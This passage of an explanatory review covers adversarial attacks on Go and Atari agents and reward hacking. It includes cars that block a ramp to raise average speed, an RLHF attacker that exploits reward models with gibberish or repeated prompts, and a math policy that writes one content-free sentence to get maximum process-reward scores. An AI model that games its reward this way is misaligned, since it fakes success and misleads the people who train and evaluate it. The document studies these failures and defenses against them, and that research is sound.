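KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, eventually a few tenths of a percent, from positions that feature these loops. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense and two others. The retrained program held up well against the original adversary, but a newly trained adversary that also used loops won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. The developers then added positions from that attack to the training, but another adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version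 at 65,536 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack, unrelated to loops, that led the December version to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions prevented it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits and used 6% as much training computation as its victim.

Their second defense alternated between training an adversary to find a weakness in the program and training the program to resist it, for nine rounds. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, after training with 26% as much computation as the program. A separate adversary that had not trained against the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% as much computation as the program. Their third defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision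 transformer, a different type of neural network, but the new program was also vulnerable to loops.

The defenses gave some protection. Attackers generally won less often when the defended programs searched more, and attacking them at high visit counts took more computation. But most of the successful attacks were variations on the same trick, and a human who understands one can easily defend against the others. The programs learned to handle the loops they had seen without learning what makes a loop vulnerable. Nobody has proved a guarantee for these defenses over a set like B(s), so the evidence for them covers only the adversaries that researchers have tried.

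### Brightness, blur and rotation

An agent can also meet changes that no attacker designed. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) altered the images in Atari games in simple ways, without using any information about the policy. Korkmaz measured the damage as a share of the largest possible drop in score, from 0 (no drop) to 1 (a drop to the game's minimum).

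For ordinary policies, these changes did about as much damage as an optimized attack. In BankHeist, rotating the picture by 1.4 degrees caused a loss of 0.997, compared with 0.982 for the attack. In JamesBond, changing the brightness and contrast caused a loss of 0.91, about twice the attack's 0.45.

Korkmaz then compared ordinary policies with policies adversarially trained by two methods. The first method used Zhang and colleagues' penalty. The second, RADIAL, computes how far a permitted perturbation could change each action's estimated value, and penalizes cases where the change might make a worse action look better.

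| Change to the picture | BankHeist: penalty | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: ordinary | Pong: penalty | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 1.0 | 0.992 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Compression artifacts | 0.960 | 1.0 | 0.984 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.962 |

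These figures are not evidence that adversarial training makes policies more fragile. Korkmaz reused the settings from the first experiment, in which ordinary policies had already lost nearly all their performance, so adversarially trained policies could hardly do worse. Where the difference is large, it favors adversarial training, as with the penalized BankHeist policy, which blur barely affected.

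Korkmaz found evidence of greater fragility in a further experiment that varied the strength of the changes. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel made the adversarially trained policy collapse almost completely but barely affected the ordinary policy. Korkmaz reports that adversarially trained policies were also less robust across a wide range of settings for contrast, rotation and compression artifacts. The experiment did not include blur.

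The certificates are consistent with this collapse. If the brightness figures use the usual 0–255 pixel scale, even the smallest change is about three times the certified limit of one step.

Korkmaz's earlier study suggests a reason. Korkmaz computed the smallest perturbations that changed an agent's action and measured how rapidly they varied across the picture. The perturbations were smoother and had less fine detail against adversarially trained policies than against ordinary ones, which suggests that training had shifted the weakness from fine patterns to broad ones. A uniform change in brightness is the broadest possible pattern. This explanation would also fit the BankHeist result for blur, which removes fine detail, but neither study tests it directly.

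Pinto and colleagues found the opposite with robots: training against pushes helped them handle changes in mass and friction that were absent from training. The results may differ because extra friction acts much like a push, while brightening an image is very different from perturbing each pixel by one brightness step.

### Backgrounds and other spurious features

Adversarial training can also increase reliance on spurious features, as it did for the mouse with two signals. The best evidence from trained networks comes from image classifiers. Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. Ten had trained against attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel, and ten against attacks with a limit on the total change to the image. Each group included two network sizes and five attack budgets.

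One test used images of objects pasted onto new backgrounds, taken from pictures of either the same class or random classes. A classifier that relies on backgrounds loses more accuracy with the random ones. Nine of the ten classifiers trained against perturbations with a total budget lost more than their ordinary counterparts, compared with five of the ten trained against perturbations with a limit on each pixel. The largest effect was a relative drop of 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network of the same size. These results match the paper's theory, in which training with a total budget more strongly encourages a model to spread its weight over spurious features.

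Only some changes of environment produced this effect. Adversarially trained classifiers are less accurate on normal pictures, so Moayeri and colleagues compared how much of its normal accuracy each classifier kept. On pictures with added noise, blur and similar corruptions, adversarially trained and ordinary classifiers kept about the same share. On photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions, the adversarially trained ones kept less. Corruptions affect an object and its background alike, whereas the household photographs separate objects from their usual surroundings. Brightening a whole frame doesn't separate objects from their surroundings either, so Korkmaz's brightness result probably has a different cause.

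These experiments used classifiers, which don't pursue goals over time, so they only suggest what would happen to an agent trained with the cheese usually in the corner. The effect may also depend on how often the pattern fails in the training data, as it did in Wang and colleagues' theory.

In a final experiment, Moayeri and colleagues added a spurious feature. They gave most pictures in five classes a slight red tint and most pictures in the other five a slight green one, trained classifiers on them, and attacked the classifiers on test pictures with the same tints. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the classifier was under attack, so measuring only that accuracy would have made the tint look like an improvement.

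## What happens when a policy is optimized for the wrong reward?

A wrong reward can cause harm even without an attacker or a new environment, because training itself can lead the agent to states where the proxy reward no longer tracks what the designer wanted.

### The car that blocks the ramp

In one simulated traffic task, a training algorithm controls a few autonomous cars among many human drivers on a highway with an on-ramp. The designer wants short commutes, so the true reward is the negative of the total commute time. The proxy reward is average speed. With ordinary drivers, the two rewards rise together because faster traffic shortens commutes.

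An agent trained to maximize average traffic speed learns to stop an autonomous car on the highway ramp. Suppose there are 20 cars. If they all merge, the highway slows and every car drives at 25 meters per second. If the autonomous car stops on the ramp and holds one other car behind it, the remaining 18 can drive at 30, and the average over all 20 is 27. Blocking the ramp therefore raises the proxy reward, even though the two stopped cars never arrive and their commute times grow for as long as the simulation runs.

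*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) introduced this task as a test of reward hacking, along with two others that later papers reuse. In the pandemic task, a policy sets the lockdown level for a simulated population after seeing test results, and the proxy reward leaves out the political cost of its decisions. In the glucose task, a policy gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Pan and colleagues used health risk as the proxy reward and monetary cost as the true reward. The later papers swapped the two, so their glucose results concern a different misspecification.

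The proxy rewards are misspecified in three ways. Some give the right considerations the wrong weights, some replace one quantity with another, such as commute time with speed, and some measure the right quantity over too small an area or period.

Pan and colleagues then varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training length, how finely the agent could choose its actions and how noisy its observations were. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy return and a lower true return. Five of the nine proxy rewards produced misaligned policies, and four showed what the paper calls a phase transition, a threshold of capability at which behavior changes abruptly and the true return drops. In the traffic task, the autonomous car merged under smaller networks but stopped under larger ones, so a designer who had observed only the smaller networks would have had no warning. Zhuang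 and Hadfield-Menell's model also predicts that stronger optimization of an incomplete reward does more harm, but it doesn't predict that the harm will be sudden.

In the same experiments, average speed and the commute-time reward were negatively correlated under the policies that Pan and colleagues trained, which makes speed look like a poor proxy. Under a standard model of human driving, the correlation is positive. Both results can be right, because the correlation between two rewards depends on which policy generates the situations where it is measured.

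### What makes a proxy reward reasonable

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base a definition on this dependence in *Correlated Proxies*. They argue that designers choose a proxy reward with some familiar range of behavior in mind, and they represent that behavior by a reference policy, which in the traffic task is the model of human driving.

The definition of an *r-correlated* proxy reward uses the reference policy's occupancy measure, μ_ref, which is the share of discounted time the policy spends in each state-action pair. Subtracting each reward's average under μ_ref and dividing by its standard deviation under μ_ref puts the proxy and true rewards on a common scale. If P is the normalized proxy reward and Z is the normalized true reward, the proxy is r-correlated when the average of P·Z under μ_ref equals r and r is positive.

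This rules out unreasonable proxies, such as the negative of the true reward, but allows the proxy and true rewards to differ by any amount in situations that the reference policy never reaches. Earlier definitions were stricter. One required that optimizing the proxy reward never lower the true return, which permits little besides rescaled copies of the true reward. Another required the difference between the two rewards to stay within a fixed bound in every state, which fails when the difference can grow without limit, as it can for a commute that never ends.

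Laidlaw and colleagues also set a threshold for reward hacking, which is the reference policy's true return. A policy that optimizes a correlated proxy reward is hacking it if the policy's true return is below that threshold, since the designer would have been better off keeping the reference policy. A policy above the threshold is not reward hacking, even if a much better policy exists. Whether a policy counts as reward hacking therefore depends on the choice of reference policy, and a poor reference policy makes the threshold low.

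The definition doesn't help when an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. In that case the proxy and true rewards are identical, so r is 1 and there is no discrepancy to guard against.

### A penalty for unfamiliar situations

Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so a policy that blocks the ramp spends its time where the reference policy does not. Laidlaw and colleagues penalize this departure. They measure it with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the new policy's occupancy measure, μ, and the reference policy's:

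χ² = Σ (μ − μ_ref)² / μ_ref,

where the sum runs over all pairs of state and action. Dividing by μ_ref makes rare situations expensive. Suppose a policy spends half its time stopped on the ramp and there are only two kinds of situation, stopped and moving. If the reference policy is stopped 10% of the time, χ² is about 1.8. If it is stopped 1% of the time, χ² is about 24.

Let E be the average of the normalized proxy reward P under the new policy. It is the improvement in proxy return over the reference policy, in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the improvement in true return, also in standard deviations, is at least

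(1/r) · (E − √(1 − r²) · √χ²).

The right side does not contain the true reward, so an algorithm can try to maximize it without knowing the true reward. In practice, the algorithm maximizes the proxy return minus λ√χ². In the theory, λ equals √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy reward, so the penalty is heavier when the proxy reward is less reliable.

Computing χ² directly would require knowing how often each policy visits every situation. The method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), instead trains a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish situations visited by the new policy from those visited by the reference policy. A well-trained discriminator's output gives the ratio μ/μ_ref, and at each step ORPO subtracts an amount proportional to that ratio from the reward.

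#### Why penalizing actions is not enough

A simpler penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state. It is the standard safeguard when companies tune language models on a learned reward, and Laidlaw and colleagues show that in this setting it is equivalent to a penalty on occupancy. In a longer task, it can miss the problem because small changes in action accumulate.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for a very broad class of penalties on actions, some environment exists in which a policy improves the penalized score while its true return falls below the reference policy's. Their proof uses an example like this one. An agent starts in a good state almost every time, and one of its actions leads to a bad state that it can't leave. The reference policy takes that action with probability 1% at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, it spends half its discounted time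 in the bad state. A new policy that takes the action with probability 2% has nearly the same action probabilities but spends two-thirds of its discounted time there. If the proxy reward is higher in the bad state, training will push the policy toward taking that action more often.

Similarly, in the glucose task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the reference policy's actions and saves money, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

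#### Results

The table gives the median true return over five training runs. Higher is better, and both penalties use the χ² divergence.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy reward, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy reward, penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
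| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, all three policies did far worse than the reference policy. Penalizing divergence from the reference policy's actions prevented this, but improved on the reference policy only in traffic. Penalizing divergence from its occupancy improved on it in every task. This achieved about 85% of the improvement available from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The pandemic proxy reward omits political cost, so staying close to the reference policy can keep that cost from rising sharply, but the policy has no incentive to reduce it.

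Laidlaw and colleagues also tried the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which language-model training normally uses. It penalizes rare situations more gently than the χ² divergence does. If a situation becomes 100 times as common as under the reference policy, the KL penalty grows with the logarithm of 100, about 4.6, while the χ² penalty grows with 100. With a KL penalty on the states visited, the median traffic return was −1.34 thousand, but the standard deviation across the five runs was 22.6 thousand, so at least one run must have performed very badly. The KL penalty did better in the pandemic task, where its median of −10.24 was the best of any penalty.

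### Training for the worst reward that fits

ORPO optimizes one proxy reward while keeping the policy close to familiar behavior. Liu and colleagues instead consider all rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. They find the one under which the current policy does worst, then train the policy to do as well as possible under it. The inner minimum of this max-min problem has an exact formula, even though the set contains infinitely many rewards.

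Liu and colleagues derive it with Lagrange multipliers and then use a geometric argument to confirm that it is the true minimum. The geometry is easier to follow. Any normalized reward Z in the set splits into two parts:

Z = r·P + √(1 − r²)·U.

The first part, r·P, is the share of the true reward Z that the proxy reward P captures. The second part, √(1 − r²)·U, is everything else. Under the reference policy, U has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with P. Under the new policy, the average of P is E, so the average of Z is r·E plus √(1 − r²) times the average of U. The only unknown is how low the average of U can go.

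Let D = μ/μ_ref − 1, the relative change in how much time the policy spends in each situation. For any normalized reward, its average under the new policy equals the average of that reward times D under the reference policy. The average of D² under the reference policy is χ². Now split D as well. The part of D that lines up with P has squared size E², which leaves χ² − E² for the rest. Because U is uncorrelated with P, only the rest can change U's average, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change to √(χ² − E²) in either direction. The worst reward reaches this limit by making U low exactly where the policy has increased its time for reasons that the proxy reward doesn't account for. The improvement in true return is therefore at least

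r·E − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − E²).

If r = 0.6, then √(1 − r²) = 0.8. Suppose training has raised the proxy return by E = 1.5 standard deviations. If χ² = 3.25, then χ² − E² = 1 and the bound is 0.9 − 0.8 = +0.1, so the policy is certain to beat the reference policy by at least 0.1 standard deviations. If another policy reaches the same proxy return by departing further from the reference policy, with χ² = 6.25, then χ² − E² = 4 and the bound is 0.9 − 1.6 = −0.7. That policy might still be better than the reference, but the bound no longer excludes reward hacking.

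For the same two policies, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound gives +0.096 and −0.83. It is slightly looser because it treats the whole departure as potentially harmful, including the part that raised the proxy return. But when E is positive, both bounds are above zero exactly when E² exceeds (1 − r²)χ², which in the example means a χ² below about 3.5. The newer bound gives a more precise worst case for each policy, but it doesn't show that any additional policies are safe.

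#### Results

Liu and colleagues trained policies on the same three tasks. They also retrained ORPO, training its discriminator more thoroughly, because the original version updated it only a few times per round and so underestimated how far the policy had moved from the reference policy. In the table, "true" is the average true return over five runs. "Worst" is the bound just derived, with r set to 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for glucose. The reference policy's worst case is 0 by definition, since it does not depart from itself.

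| Policy | Traffic: true | Traffic: worst | Pandemic: true | Pandemic: worst | Glucose: true (thousands) | Glucose: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −1,004 | 0 | −12.01 | 0 | −79.7 | 0 |
| ORPO | −666 | −19,600 | −12.84 | −5,310,000 | −49.7 | −27.5 |
| ORPO, better discriminator | −799 | −13,500 | −11.06 | −4,460,000 | −48.3 | −8.8 |
| Max-min | −750 | −268 | −11.01 | −63 | −48.2 | −1.7 |

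The traffic returns are not comparable with those of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose reference policy scored −2,280. In this table, max-min training had by far the best worst case of the trained policies in every task. Its true return was about the same as the better-trained ORPO's in the pandemic and glucose tasks, and the original ORPO had the highest true return in traffic. In the pandemic task, the original ORPO did worse than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Their experiments had shown an improvement in that task.

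Every trained policy has a negative worst case, however, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any of them beats the reference policy. Fully maximizing the bound would give a value of at least 0, because training could return the reference policy unchanged, so these training processes clearly stopped well short of the maximum. The improvements in true return are real, but they were measured with only one true reward per task.

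#### Narrowing the set of rewards

Some of the rewards in the set are absurd, and preparing for them may make a policy too cautious. Liu and colleagues therefore tried a linear version that considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. For traffic, the features in the proxy reward are speed, acceleration and headway, the distance between vehicles. The linear version's true returns were −675 in traffic and −9.90 in the pandemic task, both higher than the general version's. Its worst case over weighted sums of the proxy reward's features was positive in both tasks, at +0.20 and +0.65 respectively.

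The linear guarantee holds only if the true reward is built from the proxy reward's features. The true traffic reward also includes commute time, and the true pandemic reward also includes political cost. When Liu and colleagues recalculated the worst case using the true reward's features, it fell to −0.12 for traffic and −0.17 for the pandemic. The guarantee failed because the designer had left these terms out of the proxy reward, which is a common way to misspecify one.

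The worst-case weights can still help diagnose problems with the proxy reward. For the general max-min policy in traffic, nearly all the weight fell on headway, so a designer could start by checking whether the proxy treats the gaps between cars correctly.

### Where the guarantee stops

Both bounds require that the new policy never enter a situation that the reference policy never enters. Otherwise the worst case is unlimited, however small the share of time involved. In traffic, ORPO spent about 0.04% of its discounted time in such situations. Better discriminator training halved this, and Liu and colleagues detected none with max-min training. The worst-case figures exclude runs that entered these situations, so ORPO's real worst case in traffic is even lower than the table shows.

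They also detected no unvisited situations for any policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but they suspect that the discriminator may have missed some. The discriminator is a neural network that learns from samples, so its estimates are least reliable for events that are rare or absent in them, and the guarantee depends on its estimates for those events.

Avoiding unfamiliar situations also has a drawback, because neither bound can reflect an improvement that requires doing something the reference policy never does. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this can also happen in familiar situations. For every r between 0 and 1, they construct a problem in which some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards without entering an unfamiliar situation, but no policy has a bound above zero.

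#### Choosing r

The other requirement is the value of r, but calculating it takes the true reward, which the designer is assumed not to have. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths and reported, for each type of penalty, the one that produced the highest true return. This fairly compares the best that each penalty can do, but a designer who couldn't measure the true return couldn't choose a strength this way. In the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, the weakest χ² penalties they tried were a hundredth of the proxy reward's standard deviation. A penalty that weak matches the theory's recommendation only if the correlation is about 0.99995.

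Liu and colleagues chose r without using the true reward. They trained a policy at each value from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best worst-case return. In all three tasks, the policy they kept beat the reference. The comparison between trained policies isn't quite even, because they scored each policy at the r it was trained with, and a higher r gives a milder worst case for policies with a positive proxy return. For traffic, they also compared three of the policies at the same values of r, and the one trained at 0.3 did best at every value.

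Most of the other values of r would have been bad choices. Of the nine max-min policies in each task, only two in traffic, three in the pandemic task and three in glucose had a higher true return than the reference policy. The other 19 of the 27 policies were reward hacking by the definition the method is built on. With penalties calculated from the same nine values, ORPO beat the reference policy seven times in traffic, twice in the pandemic task and six times in glucose. A designer who guessed r would therefore have been safer with ORPO in two of the three tasks, although max-min training had the better worst case when r was well chosen.

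Overestimating the correlation r also invalidates the bound. In the worked example, the policy with χ² = 3.25 had a guaranteed gain of 0.1 at r = 0.6. If the real correlation is 0.5, the bound is 0.75 − 0.87, or about −0.12, so it no longer guarantees a gain.

Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r by obtaining the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's situations and using the low end of the confidence interval. This is often feasible, since people can judge familiar behavior more easily than they can write down a reward for it, but it may take many judgments. Suppose the sample correlation is 0.6. With 100 independent samples, the 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71, and at the low end the example's bound is −0.20. With 1,000 samples, the low end rises to 0.56 and the bound to +0.01. Samples from a single simulator run are not independent, so more would be needed. Sampling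 from the reference policy also doesn't help with situations that policy never visits.

The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) does not require choosing r. It trains several estimates of future return, collects several reward ratings for each situation, and gives the reward less weight where the estimates or the ratings disagree. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking. The method assumes that the proxy reward is most wrong where disagreement is greatest, which is plausible for noisy ratings but not for average speed. A simulator measures speed exactly, and after enough training the estimates may all predict that blocking the ramp raises it. The method could then leave the reward at nearly full weight in the situation where it is most misleading.

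## Is exploiting a learned reward model a kind of adversarial attack?

A designer can write down average traffic speed as a proxy reward, but nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. Designers therefore train a neural network to supply the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for language models, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a network called a *reward model* learns to score responses so that the scores predict people's choices. If two responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

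e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from its starting point. The reward model is both a proxy reward that a policy can hack and a neural network vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

### The policy as an attacker

Amodei, Olah and colleagues wrote in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that a learning system has an "adversarial relationship with its reward function", because training favors whatever scores highly, intended or not, while the reward function stays fixed. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks and colleagues applied this to learned rewards. Training one network to maximize a reward computed by another pushes it toward the other network's errors, much as an attacker searches for adversarial examples. They concluded that learned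 reward functions need adversarial robustness. FAR.AI takes the same view in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), adding that the adversary may be just a simple optimization process such as gradient descent.

In RLHF, the policy produces the inputs and the reward model is the victim, whereas in attacks on a policy's observations the victim is the policy. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) points out that an optimizer need not keep to small distortions of an existing input. But an agent can't give its reward model arbitrary inputs, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues note in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), because it has to bring those inputs about in its environment. This restricts a robot much more than a language model, whose output goes directly into the reward model.

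### Training reward models on attacks

If reward hacking is a kind of attack, training a reward model to withstand deliberate attacks should reduce it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested this by training a language model to attack a reward model R₁, with another reward model R₂ as a rough check on quality. The attacker received a reward of R₁ − λR₂ for any response that R₁ scored above the average for ordinary responses, and a lower reward for anything else. With λ above 1, it learned to write responses that R₁ scored high and R₂ scored very low.

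An attack succeeded if the reward model scored a response above an alternative that judges thought was better. Human judges confirmed 100% of the attacks on a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, 83% on a Nemotron model with 70 billion and 79% on one with 340 billion. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. The smaller Nemotron model rewarded gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and the larger one rewarded text without punctuation.

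Ordinary training was a much less effective form of attack. When the researchers trained policies for three times as long as was useful, only 18% to 24% of the resulting attacks succeeded.

They then added about 1,000 pairs to the reward model's training data, each with an ordinary response marked as better than an attack. After two rounds of attacking and retraining, the attack stopped working. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as before. Adding more pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another. The method also misses any bad response that both reward models overrate, because it finds attacks by looking for responses on which the two models disagree.

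Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, used a wider range of attacks and got a smaller benefit. Combining several types of adversarial training reduced the success rate of simple edits, such as swapped letters and repeated words, from 93% to 63%. The success rate of plausible word substitutions fell only from 99% to 97%. When they used RLHF with a larger reward model trained in the same way, an AI judge preferred the resulting policy's answers in 46% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's in 43%, with the rest tied. The difference was statistically significant, so resisting attacks does help against reward hacking, but only a little in this experiment.

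### What ordinary training finds that an attack misses

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) compared deliberate perturbations directly with what reinforcement learning finds, using process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. Skywork's models estimate the solution's chance of success at each step, and the last estimate is the reward. Qwen's model looks for the first mistake, and its lowest step score is the reward.

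The researchers first used GPT-4o to alter either a solution or its question. Rephrasing a solution changed its score by 0.02 or less on average. Changing the numbers in the question, so that the solution no longer answered it, lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.85 but the Skywork model's by only 0.45.

Next, they used gradients to find 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions, and added the same tokens to eight solutions from another year's competition. Finally, they trained a small language model on competition problems, with a process reward model as the only source of reward.

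| Process reward model | Score before and after adding the tokens | Reward reached by reinforcement learning | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.305 → 0.924 | above 0.8 | 4% at most |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.320 → 0.377 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.287 → 0.245 | 1.0 | 0% |

The small Skywork model was vulnerable to both the optimized tokens and reinforcement learning, as we would expect if exploiting a reward model is like an adversarial attack. The Qwen model resisted the tokens, but reinforcement learning drove its reward to the maximum within 100 steps. The policy stopped doing mathematics and always wrote "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no mistakes, so no step gets a low score. The token attack could not have found this exploit because it could only add to an existing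 solution, whereas the policy could leave the solution out. A reward model can therefore pass an attack test and still fail against a policy that can change its output in ways the test didn't allow.

The policy trained against the Skywork model learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. Its solutions to new problems scored 0.641 on average, compared with 0.246 before training. Rephrasing them lowered the score to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from wording. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02. If the two models are similarly sensitive to wording, training amplified a weakness that barely affects scores for ordinary text.

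### Discounting fragile scores

Another approach perturbs the reward model's parameters instead of its inputs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses a training method in which the language model writes several responses to each prompt. The *advantage* A of a response is its score minus the average score of the responses to that prompt. Training makes a response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, so an error that flips the sign of A changes the response's probability in the wrong direction.

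The last layer of a typical reward model computes the score as w·h + b, where h is a list of numbers describing the response, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The advantage is then w·(h − h̄), where h̄ is the group's average h. Changing w by a vector of length ε can change the advantage by at most ε‖h − h̄‖. The smallest change that brings the advantage to zero, beyond which its sign flips, is therefore

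Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two responses in a group both have an advantage of 0.5, but one lies at distance 1 from the group's average h and the other at distance 10. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.05, so with ε = 0.1 the multipliers are 0.8 and −1. Training then encourages the typical response slightly less strongly and discourages the unusual one, even though the reward model gave both the same score.

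Ono and colleagues measured quality with a separate AI model that the policy never trained on. For the smallest language model, which summarized online posts, the share of summaries judged better than human-written ones rose from 21% to 60%. The method had the highest average in five of six combinations of model and task. In the sixth, it scored 66%, about the same as unprotected training, while a rival method that modifies the reward model's training scored 78%. With a very small KL penalty, the method did not prevent reward hacking. The researchers also used the judging model to choose every method's settings, which a designer without a trustworthy measure of quality could not do.

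### A stable reward for the wrong thing

Ono and colleagues' method discounts scores that a small change would reverse. It offers no protection when the reward model is firmly wrong, because Δ is then large. *HARVE* (2026) provides some evidence of such errors. It tested eight open reward models on pairs containing a good response and one designed to exploit the reward model. On average, the models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. But when the exploit was to remove hedges, one model scored the good response higher in only 21% of pairs. Chance would give 50%, so this model seems to have a consistent bias toward confident wording.

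*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) attributes reward hacking to spurious factors, such as length or style, that affect the predicted reward but not the true one. The clearest demonstration, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), uses simulated robots. Tien, He and colleagues generated runs of varying quality, used the true reward to label the better run in each pair, and trained a reward model on 52,326 pairs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

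| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The failing policies scored higher on the learned rewards than the successful ones did, so they had successfully optimized those rewards. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training runs, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. In the feeding task, nearly all training runs approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favor a lower signed distance to the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon toward and even behind the patient's head.

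This error doesn't require the learned reward to be sensitive to small perturbations. To simplify, let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, negative if the spoon is behind it. The right reward is −|d| and the learned reward is −d, so the two are identical in front of the mouth. Moving the spoon by one centimeter changes either reward by at most one centimeter's worth, so the learned reward is as stable as the right one. But the right reward is highest at the mouth, while the learned reward keeps rising as the spoon moves behind the head.

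Like the cheese-reward mouse, the feeding robot failed because of a pattern in the training data. But here the reward model learned the pattern, and the robot optimized the resulting proxy reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this mistake reward confusion.

Reward hacking therefore resembles an attack in how the search works, since the policy ends up in situations that the reward model overrates. But the comparison can mislead readers about the remedy, because making the reward model less sensitive to small changes would not fix the feeding robot's error.

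### Which errors more data can repair

For repairs, it matters more whether someone can supply a correct label than whether the error counts as adversarial. For a given response, let t be the true reward, h the score implied by people's labels and r the reward model's score. The reward model's error splits into two parts:

r − t = (r − h) + (h − t).

Adversarial data can reduce r − h, the difference between the reward model and the labels, but not h − t, the difference between the labels and what the designer wants. This is because a search for cases where the reward model and the labels disagree misses those where both are wrong in the same way.

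Gibberish in the middle of an answer and a spoon behind a patient's head belong to r − h. Anyone who saw them would label them correctly, so the difficulty is finding them and collecting enough labels, which can take many rounds. FAR.AI warns that a policy may find new exploits faster than people can label them. Tien and colleagues repeatedly labeled runs from their latest policy using the true reward, then retrained the reward model and the policy, but the policy still performed poorly after 50 rounds.

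Correct labels help only if the reward model can observe what the labels depend on. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model could observe the food. Labels also may not show why people prefer one option, for instance if the larger of two cubes always has the same color. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) addresses this by collecting people's reasons along with their preferences.

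Errors in the labels themselves, h − t, need a different remedy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from person to person. Random mistakes should average out as the data grow, although in one of Tien and colleagues' experiments, with just under 3% of the labels wrong, more data seemed to make the policy worse. Mistakes that raters share don't average out. If raters reward confident wording or detailed advice on shoplifting, more of their labels will teach the reward model to reward them more reliably. Replacing people with an AI judge can introduce shared mistakes too. Human judges confirmed 83% of the attacks on the smaller Nemotron model, but one AI judge confirmed 24%.

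A designer can tell which part of the error dominates by judging the policy's highest-scoring outputs under both the original labeling procedure and a more careful one. If an output gets a low rating under the original procedure, adding it to the training data may fix the reward model. If it gets a low rating only under the more careful procedure, the designer has to change the raters, their instructions or the question they answer. The sentence that earned full marks from the Qwen model is an example of the second case. Raters asked whether it contains a mistake would correctly say no, so more labels of that type would not lower its score, but they would immediately reject it if asked whether it solves the problem.

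## How does a changed environment reveal that an agent learned the wrong goal?

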